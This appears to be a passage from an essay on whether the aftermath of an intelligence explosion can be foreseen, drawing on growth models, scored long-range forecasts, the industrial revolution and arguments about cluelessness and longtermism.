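*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a whole economy. Progress in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In the paper's simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, an economy with full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere reaches a singularity within six years. In World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the same economists explain that whether growth becomes explosive depends on labour's present share of the economy, how steeply returns diminish in technologies such as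 algorithms and hardware, and how many tasks in each sector machines have taken over.

The six-year figure means that something outside the model must intervene by then. It might be a shortage of energy, a war, a law, or the time it takes to build things. The models also show little about quality. Ord notes that if A is efficiency, the equations describe a growing number of equally able workers. He calls this a labour explosion and notes that an actual explosion of intelligence remains to be modelled. A growth rate doesn't show who will own the machines or whether people will still govern themselves.

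Still, anyone who accepts one of these models has made a quantitative prediction about a world with automated research, so they can't also cite that model as evidence that such a world is unpredictable.

### How likely is an explosion?

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), 22 researchers review the evidence. They include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers define an explosion as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less, and they find a coherent path to one through software alone. They give weight to estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high after full automation, and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster than today's within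 about a year and a half.

Chan and colleagues describe much of the evidence as preliminary or mixed. Researchers need computers to run experiments, and the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, though nobody knows whether they do. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and a training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains are not yet large enough for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching that level.

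The estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, who are cautious about them. They attribute the disagreement among experts to a lack of strong evidence and say that work so far has relied on flawed data and models. For example, they estimated research effort on language models partly by counting published papers, which leaves out useful work from other areas of AI. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers also disagreed about whether an explosion is possible.

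Thorstad doubts that growth could stay fast for long enough. Ideas do get harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. In the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because firms spent vastly more on it. But r already accounts for diminishing returns. It is unclear whether artificial researchers would multiply quickly enough to offset them, as human researchers did in the chip industry for decades.

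His argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine tenths of the work in a process speeds up without limit and the rest not at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if automation advances fast enough. Automating 99% of the work, for example, would raise the maximum speedup from ten times to a hundred. Nobody has good data on which tasks will remain unautomated.

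Thorstad also observes that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in measures such as chess ratings. Whether the gains are linear depends on the scale. Each 400-point rise in rating multiplies by ten the game points a player can expect to win for each one lost, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

His most persuasive point is that supporters' argument requires fast growth to continue through many orders of magnitude, and a recent value of r can't establish that it will. He wrote before AI systems did much AI research. Anthropic has since reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March (cited by Chan and colleagues). This makes full automation much more plausible, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen afterwards.

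Nobody can therefore give a well-founded probability of an intelligence explosion. But this is ordinary uncertainty, because the possible outcomes are known: either an explosion happens or it doesn't. A forecaster can work out what follows from each.

### A century in a decade

Prediction might fail even if progress falls well short of an explosion. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI could well produce a century of technological progress in a decade. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima six years and eight months later, in August 1945. At ten times the pace, that would have taken eight months.

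Faster change might shorten the time over which forecasts stay useful. For example, if they stay useful over 25 years of ordinary change, and change becomes ten times faster, they will stay useful for only 2.5 calendar years. This assumes that a forecast goes wrong in proportion to how much technology has changed, and the 25-year figure was chosen only to make the arithmetic easy.

That assumption is doubtful for several reasons. Some sources of forecast error, such as elections, births and the weather, don't speed up with technology. If technology causes half of the error and these other sources cause the rest, a tenfold speed-up in technology makes errors build up 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5 times as fast, and the 25 years shrink to about four and a half. If technology causes only a tenth of the error, they shrink to about thirteen.

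Fast change can be regular enough to forecast. Computer chips changed more than almost anything else between 1972 and 2022, yet their progress was among the easiest to predict. Forecasts fail when change is irregular, and speeding change up tenfold would not necessarily make it less regular.

On the other hand, technology in a compressed century would speed up more than the institutions that control it. The nuclear powers signed their first treaty restricting weapons tests in 1963, eighteen years after Hiroshima. If weapons technology had advanced ten times as fast while diplomacy took just as long, they would have had 180 years' worth of new weapons by then. Nobody has seen technology get so far ahead of institutions, so the past would be a worse guide than the figure of 2.5 years suggests.

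MacAskill and Moorhouse still try to forecast the consequences of rapid change. They list problems they expect if a century of progress is compressed into much less time, including new weapons of mass destruction, seizures of power, and disputes over the rights of digital minds. They also ask which decisions can wait.

### How quickly society takes things in

All of this assumes that discoveries soon change how people live, which Max More questioned in his 1998 comment on Vinge. He had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI. But he argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, firms and other machines to change the world, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. He expected "a Surge, not a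 Singularity", with progress faster than ever before but no break in history.

In emails with Hanson and other colleagues, Finney suggested that laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them, causing a "social shear" in which some people rushed ahead and others held back. Hanson answered that there had always been many more ideas than anyone could put into practice, and that the speed at which people could absorb change had long been one of the limits on growth.

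The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest recent case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products and from diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt the products and adjust to them. They expect diffusion to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They compare it, for example, with the spread of electricity in factories. Owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which took about forty years.

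If they are right, Popper's argument matters less for the next few decades, because much of the change in that time will come from methods that people have already invented and that forecasters can study now.

AI companies are an exception to slow diffusion. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic went from low single digits to over 80% in about sixteen months. One would expect adoption to be fastest in software, because programmers can test code in seconds and undo most mistakes, so this doesn't show that hospitals or power companies will move as quickly. But AI research is also mostly software, so the technology could advance quickly inside a few firms while daily life elsewhere changed slowly, which is roughly the shear that Finney imagined. Forecasts would then hold much longer for the average household than for the leading laboratories or their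 military customers.

Slow diffusion also protects less than it seems to, because some harms don't need widespread adoption. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI might speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it, and give it to one person at a time. People can foresee this broad effect too without knowing what the discovery will be, since the imbalance would exist for almost any new virus.

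### Wider reference classes

According to an argument from 2026, the more change you expect, the less you can predict. If you expect little change, your present circumstances are a good guide to your future ones. As you expect more, you should increasingly think of yourself as a typical member of some larger group. A highly paid American programmer who expects a moderate upheaval should move her expected income towards the American median, about $30,000 a year per person after tax, or towards the world median, about $3,500, if she expects a greater one. She could widen the group further, to everyone who has ever lived or even to all animals. In the limit, a singularity would bring infinite change, and she could predict nothing.

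The early steps are sensible. Suppose she is in the richest tenth of the world. If there is a probability w that the old order survives and keeps her there, and otherwise everyone's position is reshuffled at random, her chance of remaining in the top tenth is

w + 0.1(1 − w).

This probability is 91% if w is 0.9, 55% if w is 0.5, and 10% if w is zero. So even after a complete reshuffle, she still has a definite probability, the base rate of 10%. She has no forecast skill at that point, but she knows that she will probably not be rich.

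The final step, to knowing nothing, requires infinite change, which certain equations produce but no real economy could. A better reason for pessimism about prediction is that nobody can say how far to widen the reference class. The programmer could use all living humans, all humans in history, or all animals, and would get very different answers. But she doesn't have to choose blindly, because she knows something about the cause of the upheaval. If AI takes over mental work before manual work, for example, programmers have more to fear than plumbers, and no reference class contains that information.

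The reshuffle also concerns only her position relative to other people. Some people must rise when others fall, so we can't infer from it how well off people will be on average. If AI makes everyone ten times richer, the median person in the world will have $35,000 a year, more than the American median now. If AI makes human labour worthless and the owners of AI share nothing, the median person may have no income. To judge which is more likely, the programmer still has to forecast what AI will do and who will control it.

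## How far ahead have forecasts been accurate?

Whether people can foresee what follows superhuman AI is hard to settle by argument alone, so it helps to look at how well they have predicted more ordinary futures. Few forecasters have recorded probabilities for events decades away, and hardly anyone has checked them afterward. The best record of this kind covers nuclear weapons and national borders.

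### Twenty-five years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting probability forecasts from political experts. Most were for one to five years ahead, but in 1988 and 1997 he also asked small groups about the next 25 years. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored these answers after the last came due in 2022.

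Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one test explosion as proof, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The researchers counted people as specialists if they had worked or written on the topic. Everyone answered quickly, taking about an hour for all the nuclear questions.

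The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Topic | Years ahead | Base rate only | Specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

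At 25 years, the nuclear specialists' forecast skill (their improvement on the base rate) was about 0.5, and the other forecasters' was about 0.2. These scores understate how well they did, because the base rates were calculated with hindsight that nobody had in 1988 or 1997. On average, the specialists gave a 72% chance to the countries that went on to test a bomb within 25 years and 9% to the rest. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up article, reports that the specialists' lead was larger for longer-range forecasts.

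The skill of forecasts about borders fell from about 0.4 at ten years to about 0.1 at 25 years, and specialists did no better than anyone else. One plausible reason is that a border can move after an unexpected war or political collapse, while a nuclear bomb takes years of visible preparation.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their nuclear result depends on very few events, since only three countries changed their nuclear status (India and Pakistan in 1998, North Korea in 2006). They also acknowledge that they chose slow-moving questions to give the forecasters a better chance of being right.

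The researchers didn't ask about borders in 1988, just before the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. Their 1988 list of possible nuclear powers suggests how such an upheaval can make a forecast fail. It left out Ukraine and Kazakhstan, which became independent three years later with Soviet warheads on their soil. The researchers added them only in 1997. This is an example of unawareness, since the 1988 forecasters gave no probability for these countries because nobody had thought to ask about them.

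### Why most old forecasts cannot be scored

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser searched for other records of long-range forecasts and mostly found reasons why we can learn so little from them. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives these reasons. Many forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, without saying what such a machine would have to do. Others can't be checked because nobody collected the necessary statistics. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, and few had much to gain from being right.

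The accuracy of a forecast is hard to judge without something to compare it with. A 1972 forecast put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million in 2000, and the true figure was about 370. The predicted concentration was less than 3% too high, but the predicted rise from the 1972 level of about 327 was about a quarter too large.

Muehlhauser also examined the popular claim that, in Tetlock's earlier work, the accuracy of expert predictions fell towards chance within five years. It did fall, but by less than he had assumed when he first heard the claim.

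### Three novelists and a list of futurists

In 2022, the research firm Arb scored hundreds of predictions from about a third of the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. The three were famous for their stories rather than their accuracy. Of the predictions made at least 30 years ahead, Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%.

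In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would study documents and read books on their phone screens. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) assessed predictions by Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and concluded that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

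Holden Karnofsky, who had asked Arb for the study, found the results encouraging. He argues that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had told him that nobody can predict so far ahead. He thought getting half right was impressive when the predictions were as detailed as Asimov's and not obvious, especially since they were casual remarks by entertainers, who put in far less work than people who forecast AI today.

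The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher conclusion the same year. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. He put the physicist Michio Kaku's accuracy at 3%, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's at 7% and the business writer Patrick Dixon's at 10%. Several others made predictions too vague to score. He had to add names from memory to find people with good records, which he admits could bias the comparison. One of them, Hanson's critic Bryan Caplan, scored 100%, mostly by making cautious bets against other people's bold predictions.

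Part of the disagreement comes from studying different forecasters. Professional futurists get attention for exciting predictions, and Luu thinks most of them apply one or two big ideas to subjects they barely know. The forecasters he found accurate knew a field well and learned from their mistakes.

Markers also disagree about whether predictions came true. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis cited a list of Kurzweil's predictions and claimed that 86% were right or nearly right. Luu marked the same list and got 7%. Arb's markers accepted Heinlein's prediction that a single electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. When a reader objected, they changed the mark to "ambiguous", but the reader still thought the prediction was a complete miss.

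The rest of the disagreement is about what a score of one half means, and a short calculation shows why both sides have a point. Suppose a sceptic in 1964 would have given each of a writer's predictions a 10% chance, and half of them came true. The sceptic's Brier score is

0.5 × (0.1 − 1)² + 0.5 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.41.

Someone who gave each prediction a 50% chance scores 0.25, much better than the sceptic. Someone who was certain of all of them scores 0.5, worse than the sceptic. So predictions that come true half the time can be very informative to a reader who gives them even odds, but harmful to one who treats them as certain. Karnofsky similarly thinks past futurists were overconfident but still worth listening to.

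### Kurzweil and Vinge

Two gradings of predictions from Kurzweil's 1999 book are better evidence than either the 86% or the 7% figure, because both used a fixed list of predictions and several markers. For 2009, ten years ahead, the markers found about as many predictions true as false. For 2019, *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) split his text into 105 statements. The markers judged more than half of them plainly false, and the false or weakly false statements outnumbered the true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. The organiser still suspected that most people writing in 1999 would have done a lot worse.

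Kurzweil's usual mistake was to expect everything to speed up. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would be adding more than a year. Luu points out that the true figure in 2001 was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved his predicted date to 2029.

In 1993, Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. His forecast was unusual in giving both an earliest and a latest date. He named the years because a colleague had complained that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising success within thirty years. Vinge was right that it would not happen before 2005, and the period he gave has just over four years left.

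If Vinge's forecast comes true, that would be modest evidence that he could foresee the timing. Suppose he gave his 25-year window a 90% chance. Someone who thought every year from 1993 to 2093 equally likely would have given it a 25% chance, so success would favour Vinge's forecast over theirs by 0.9/0.25, or 3.6 to one. Success would not be evidence for or against his claim that the aftermath is unknowable.

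### What AI forecasters got right

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026. He expected huge models that handled images as well as text, training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, enormous hype, and useful AI assistants. All of this happened, though not always on his schedule. For example, he thought AI would play the negotiation game Diplomacy at expert level in 2025, but a program from Meta came close in 2022. His forecasts about society were less accurate. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate ideological territories, which has not happened on nearly the scale he described.

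Kokotajlo and four co-writers published a more detailed scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In early 2026 they graded its predictions for 2025 and found that most of the qualitative ones were on schedule, but measurable progress had gone at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a development predicted to take two years takes about three. These grades are the writers' own and cover only the scenario's first few months. Its more important social predictions, such as a large anti-AI protest in Washington, are for later dates.

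In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 specialists and 89 "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on short-range questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two groups debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

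The institute later checked the short-range forecasts. Both groups had underestimated how fast AI would progress, the specialists by less. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%. Two AI systems did so in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of about 10% to what happened, and the specialists about 25%. People who did better on the short-range questions did not hold noticeably different views on long-range risk, so these results can't be used to decide which side to believe about extinction.

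The institute's panels may still underestimate how fast AI will progress. In spring 2026, its median expert expected artificial general intelligence, under a demanding definition, by 2050 and its median superforecaster by 2047, assuming it arrives this century. The institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

### Capabilities and consequences

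Forecasts of what AI can do have been more accurate than forecasts of how it will affect society, because one laboratory can produce a new capability, but its social effects also depend on how customers, managers, courts and voters respond.

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Software has since matched or beaten radiologists on some narrow tasks. But American hospitals are short of radiologists, whose average pay rose by almost half between 2015 and 2025. Radiologists do much more than read scans, the law and insurers usually require a human to sign the report, and cheaper scans lead doctors to order more of them.

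Kurzweil made the same kind of mistake when he predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer. Dictation software worked fairly well by then, but people went on typing.

In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. He also argued that automation would not cause mass unemployment. He was right about employment, but this is weak evidence for his social forecast because the machines that would have tested it never arrived.

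Demographers have also predicted world population, a social matter, better than most people have predicted technology, because population changes slowly and most of the people who will be alive in twenty years have already been born. The accuracy of a forecast seems to depend on how quickly people can change their behaviour in response to something new.

### Do AI experts know what AI will do to society?

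*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that most disputes about whether AI will transform society come from non-technical disagreements over whether a non-biological mind is possible, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and how technology progresses over the long run. Governments often treat AI researchers as the authorities in these disputes, but knowing how to train a neural network doesn't settle any of these questions. Hinton has attributed part of his disagreement with more optimistic colleagues to temperament.

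The shape of progress is a good example. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal output to human thought, and concluded that progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil also fits accelerating curves to history. His main opponent, Theodore Modis, fits S-curves, which level off. In 2005 Modis used one to estimate that internet use would stabilise at about 72% of the population, but the figure in the United States is now about 92%. Modis said his estimate was only notional. Still, he could choose an S-curve without knowing where it would level off, which is what a forecaster most needs to know.

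Surveys of experts also suffer from selection bias. Fisher and Severini note that in the surveys Bostrom relied on for his dates in *Superintelligence* (2014), about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised, and that people who take the question seriously are more likely to reply.

These are reasons not to defer completely to AI experts, but they don't show that anyone else knows better. A sociologist who assumes that AI will stay as it is now will probably get its social effects wrong too, and the AI specialists in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress less than the generalists did. Tetlock found that specialists did better on nuclear weapons, where their knowledge helped them tell likely cases from unlikely ones, but no better on borders. This suggests giving AI researchers' forecasts extra weight on what systems will be able to do in the next few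 years, but not on wages, elections or family life, where they have no comparable record. It seems sensible to ask them what AI will be able to do, and then to ask economists, lawyers and historians how people would respond.

### Machines as forecasters

AI systems might eventually forecast accurately further ahead than any of these people. In a public tournament from July to October 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was significantly less accurate than the median of the human crowd, and its results did not differ significantly from answering 50% to every question. AI systems have improved quickly since. In October 2025, on the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test, the best language model had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better). The institute expected the models to match superforecasters around the end of 2026.

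But these questions mostly resolve within months, and greater accuracy over months may not extend forecasts much further. If skill halves with every five years of lead time, a machine that starts with a skill of 0.9 instead of 0.6 can forecast only about three years further ahead with the same skill. To forecast much further, it would have to make skill decline more slowly, perhaps by finding more slow-moving causes like those that helped the nuclear specialists.

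Nobody can quickly test whether a machine can forecast 25 years ahead, because the forecast takes 25 years to check. Asking a language model to "predict" the past doesn't work either, since its training data includes what happened. Some researchers have started training models only on text from before a chosen year, such as 1913. If one of these models forecast the following decades well, that would be good evidence of long-range skill, provided that its training data contained no later text.

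### What people foresaw of industrialisation

The industrial revolution is probably the closest we have to a full test of long-range forecasting, because it changed society as much as transformative AI is supposed to and its consequences are known.

The most famous economists of the time largely missed the Industrial Revolution. Adam Smith, who knew James Watt, wrote in 1776 that a country would eventually acquire all the riches its soil, climate and situation allowed, after which wages and profits would probably be very low. Malthus wrongly expected population growth to outrun the food supply. In the following century Britain's population more than tripled, and its people still became much richer.

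Other forecasts were more accurate. In 1791 the doctor and poet Erasmus Darwin wrote that steam would soon "drag the slow barge, or drive the rapid car". Commercial steamboats were running by 1807 and steam railways by the 1820s. He also expected steam to power flying machines. The philosopher Condorcet, writing in hiding during the French Revolution, foresaw much longer lives, equal rights for women, insurance funds for old age, and farms that fed more people from less land. Adam Smith warned that a worker who spent his life on a few simple operations would become "stupid and ignorant", and critics of factories later said much the same.

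These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because people have had two centuries to pick out the lucky guesses. A fair test would choose the writers first and then look up their predictions, as Arb did. It might still help to ask what a careful observer could have worked out from the evidence available at the time.

Trends would have shown the direction of change but not its size. Britain used about 2.5 million pounds of raw cotton in 1760 and 22 million in 1787. Someone who assumed the same rate of growth for another fifty years would have expected

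22 × (22/2.5)^(50/27) ≈ 1,230 million pounds

in 1837. The true figure was about 366 million. The forecast is more than three times too high, but someone who expected no change would have been too low by a factor of 17. A good observer could also have inferred that cheap coal would allow industry to grow beyond what rivers and forests could support, since Watt's engines were already running.

The social results were much harder to foresee. At the American Constitutional Convention in 1787, Oliver Ellsworth predicted that slavery would in time "not be a speck in our Country", because free labourers would become plentiful enough to make it useless. Then British mills' demand for cotton and the cotton-cleaning machine Eli Whitney built in 1793 made slavery more profitable than ever. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost four million in 1860.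 To avoid this mistake, Ellsworth would have had to connect spinning machines in Lancashire with plantations in Georgia through an invention that did not yet exist.

Eighteenth-century forecasters also had much worse information than we do. In 1780 Richard Price, an expert on life insurance, argued that England's population had fallen since 1688, although it was growing fast. Britain didn't hold a census until 1801. On the other hand, industrialisation took generations, so people could correct their expectations as it went along. A much faster transition would leave less time to do so.

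### Every score comes from before the transition

All of these records, including those from the industrial revolution, come from a world in which humans do the inventing and make the decisions. Vinge claims that our models will stop working when that is no longer true. Using the records as proof of forecasting skill beyond that transition assumes that he is wrong, while dismissing them completely assumes that he is right.

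A forecasting record from a quiet period favours people who expect the quiet to continue, as a result from Tetlock and colleagues shows. In 1997 the nuclear specialists in their study gave an average chance of 5% that nuclear weapons would be used in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. No such attack took place, so the specialists scored better. If one had, the specialists would have scored worse (0.85 against 0.73, where lower is better), and people would now cite the study as evidence against experts.

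Tetlock and colleagues reply that giving a good record no weight at all would require absolute certainty that some break had made the past worthless as a guide. This seems right, and it suggests a compromise. Suppose a forecaster with an excellent record gives an 80% chance to some outcome after the transition, and we would otherwise say 50%. If we think there is a 40% chance that records like this stop being informative, we should say

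0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 68%.

This estimate is less confident than the forecaster's but still well above 50%. The 40% is the weak point, because we can't estimate it from any record from before the transition.

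## What follows for decisions made now?

People are already deciding how fast to build AI, who may control it and which laws will govern it, and they can't wait until someone settles how foreseeable the consequences are. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom pointed out that if the world after the singularity were completely unpredictable, people would have no reason to try to make it go well, because they couldn't tell how their actions would affect it.

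Bostrom's objection shows that nobody can consistently believe in a complete horizon and also give advice about what lies beyond it. Vinge came close to doing both. In his 1993 essay he wrote that people were free to set the initial conditions and so make some outcomes less hostile than others, which assumes some knowledge of which conditions lead to which outcomes. The objection doesn't refute the horizon, though, because needing foresight to make a decision doesn't mean that we have it.

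The objection also helps to identify the foresight a decision needs, which is knowledge of how the options would change the outcome. One person may have good grounds for putting the chance of human survival at 70% but no idea whether a proposed law would raise or lower it. Another may have good evidence that the law would raise the chance by one percentage point, without knowing what the overall chance is. Only the second person can use what they know to decide on the law. Forecasting records mostly measure the first person's kind of knowledge.

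### Does the claim end inquiry?

Sandberg complained in the 1990s that many discussions of the singularity stopped as soon as someone said that nothing about it could be predicted, just as believers may end an argument with "It is the Will of God". He thought this also made people feel helpless. Hanson quoted him with approval, added that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried to analyse the singularity's aftermath, and asked Vinge to rebuke those fans instead. Vinge enjoyed such speculation himself, and others did more to discourage it.

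The complaint that belief in a horizon discourages research doesn't show that the belief is false, but it has some force for anyone who isn't certain the horizon exists. If a research programme costs 1 unit and would be worth 50 if there were anything to find, it is worth funding whenever the chance of finding something is above 2%. Someone who is 95% sure that the future is unknowable should therefore still fund it. This calculation leaves out the harm that research might do by making people overconfident, which could exceed the programme's cost if they then took risks they would otherwise have avoided.

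### When unforeseen effects cancel out

The consequences of ordinary actions are also hard to foresee. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used this to argue against consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. Delaying a stranger by a minute may change which child he conceives that night, and then which descendants he has for as long as humanity lasts. Almost all the consequences of almost any action are therefore unforeseeable. Lenman concluded that consequentialism gives people very little guidance.

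One reply is that the hidden effects cancel out in expectation. Take a donor who is considering whether to pay for a course in AI safety for engineers. She foresees a small benefit, worth 1 unit. The course will also affect the transition in some way that she can't foresee, making the result 1,000 units better with probability q and 1,000 units worse otherwise. Its expected value is

1 + 1,000q − 1,000(1 − q) = 1 + 1,000(2q − 1).

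If q is exactly one half, the unforeseen effects cancel out and leave the 1 unit she could foresee. If q is 0.499, the total is −1.

Hilary Greaves argued in 2016 that it is reasonable to treat hidden harm and hidden good as equally likely when every possible harm is matched by an equally plausible good. For example, delaying the stranger changes who gets born, but it is as likely to prevent a tyrant's birth as to cause one. She called this simple cluelessness and thought it harmless. In complex cluelessness, people have specific reasons to expect both good and bad hidden effects, and no clear way to weigh them. The donor is in this position because her engineers may find dangerous faults in AI systems, or they may take jobs at AI companies and help build more powerful systems sooner. If she can say only that q is between 0.4 and 0.6, the expected value is between −199 and 201, and the 1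 unit she foresaw hardly matters.

Setting q at one half makes sense only while she has no evidence about which way the hidden effects point. If she learned that most of last year's graduates now work on making AI more powerful, she would have to change her mind about that effect, and probably also about similar effects she hadn't thought of. Anyone deciding about AI today has already heard a good deal of lopsided evidence.

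### The argument from unawareness

Unawareness makes this worse, because some of the effects that matter aren't on the donor's list. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, developed a version of expected value that allows for it. A strategy gets a range of values instead of one number, with one value for each reasonable way of filling in the unknown details. One strategy is better than another only if it has a higher value under every reasonable way of filling them in. If strategy A is worth 10 to 20 and strategy B is always worth 2 more than A, B is better even though their ranges overlap. But DiGiovanni thinks the ranking of large-scale strategies nearly always depends on how we fill in the details.

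DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument as three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we must expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences everywhere, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no basis for expecting this.
3. Our understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

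Impartial concern for everyone, everywhere and at all times, therefore gives no one a reason to prefer one action over another. Other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people.

Greaves and MacAskill object that unawareness is no worse than ordinary uncertainty, since in both cases we lack information but can still weigh the possibilities. DiGiovanni replies that under ordinary uncertainty we can at least say exactly which outcomes we are weighing. Another objection is that some actions are obviously better than others, so one of the premises must be false. Most people are surer that starting a nuclear war would be bad than they are of anything in premise 1. DiGiovanni answers that we can't simply see which action has the better total consequences, and have to work it out from our beliefs about them.

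The weakest part of the argument seems to be the inference that people with only a coarse understanding can't compare their options at all. People act on rough best guesses in everyday life, usually with good enough results. DiGiovanni thinks this is justified where they understand the mechanisms deeply and have a record of success in similar cases, but that nobody has either for the long-run effects of superintelligence. Lacking both, however, might justify low confidence in a best guess rather than no confidence. DiGiovanni admits being relatively confused about the first premise and about when people should rely on best guesses.

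The argument is broader than the event horizon thesis. Even if nobody ever built a superhuman mind, it would apply to a choice as minor as which breakfast cereal to eat, provided that the person choosing cared equally about everyone who will ever live. It is a much smaller problem for someone who cares mainly about people alive now and their grandchildren, because that person has fewer consequences to add up, and some of those consequences fall within the 25 years over which forecasters have shown a little skill.

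DiGiovanni also proposes comparing forecasting methods across fields that differ in how often new considerations overturn earlier conclusions. This could show which methods remain accurate as such reversals become more frequent.

### How fast influence fades

Even if someone knows how to change the world for the better, the change may not last. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney models attempts to put the world into a better state in the hope that it stays there. Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions might affect the far future, which he takes to start 1,000 years from now.

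The main parameter in his model is r, the yearly rate of events that cancel the effect of such an attempt. If people prevent human extinction, for instance, a later catastrophe might kill everyone anyway. If they fail, another intelligent species might eventually take humanity's place. In either case it no longer matters what they did. The probability that no such event has happened after t years is

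e^(−rt),

so influence fades in the way a radioactive substance decays, halving every 0.69/r years.

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is on health programmes in poor countries, which he expects to provide 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is on reducing the risk of extinction. He assumes, very cautiously, that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for 1,000 years, it would raise its chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, and so raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If humanity stays on Earth and produces as much value each year as it does now, the money spent on extinction risk is worth roughly

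(1.2 × 10⁻⁸) / r

times as much as the health programmes, as long as r is not so small that the Earth becomes uninhabitable first. In his other scenario, humanity starts to settle other stars in 1,000 years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light.

| Cancelling events per year (r) | Time for influence to halve | Value if humanity stays on Earth (health programmes = 1) | Value if humanity settles the stars |
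|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 690 years | 0.000012 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
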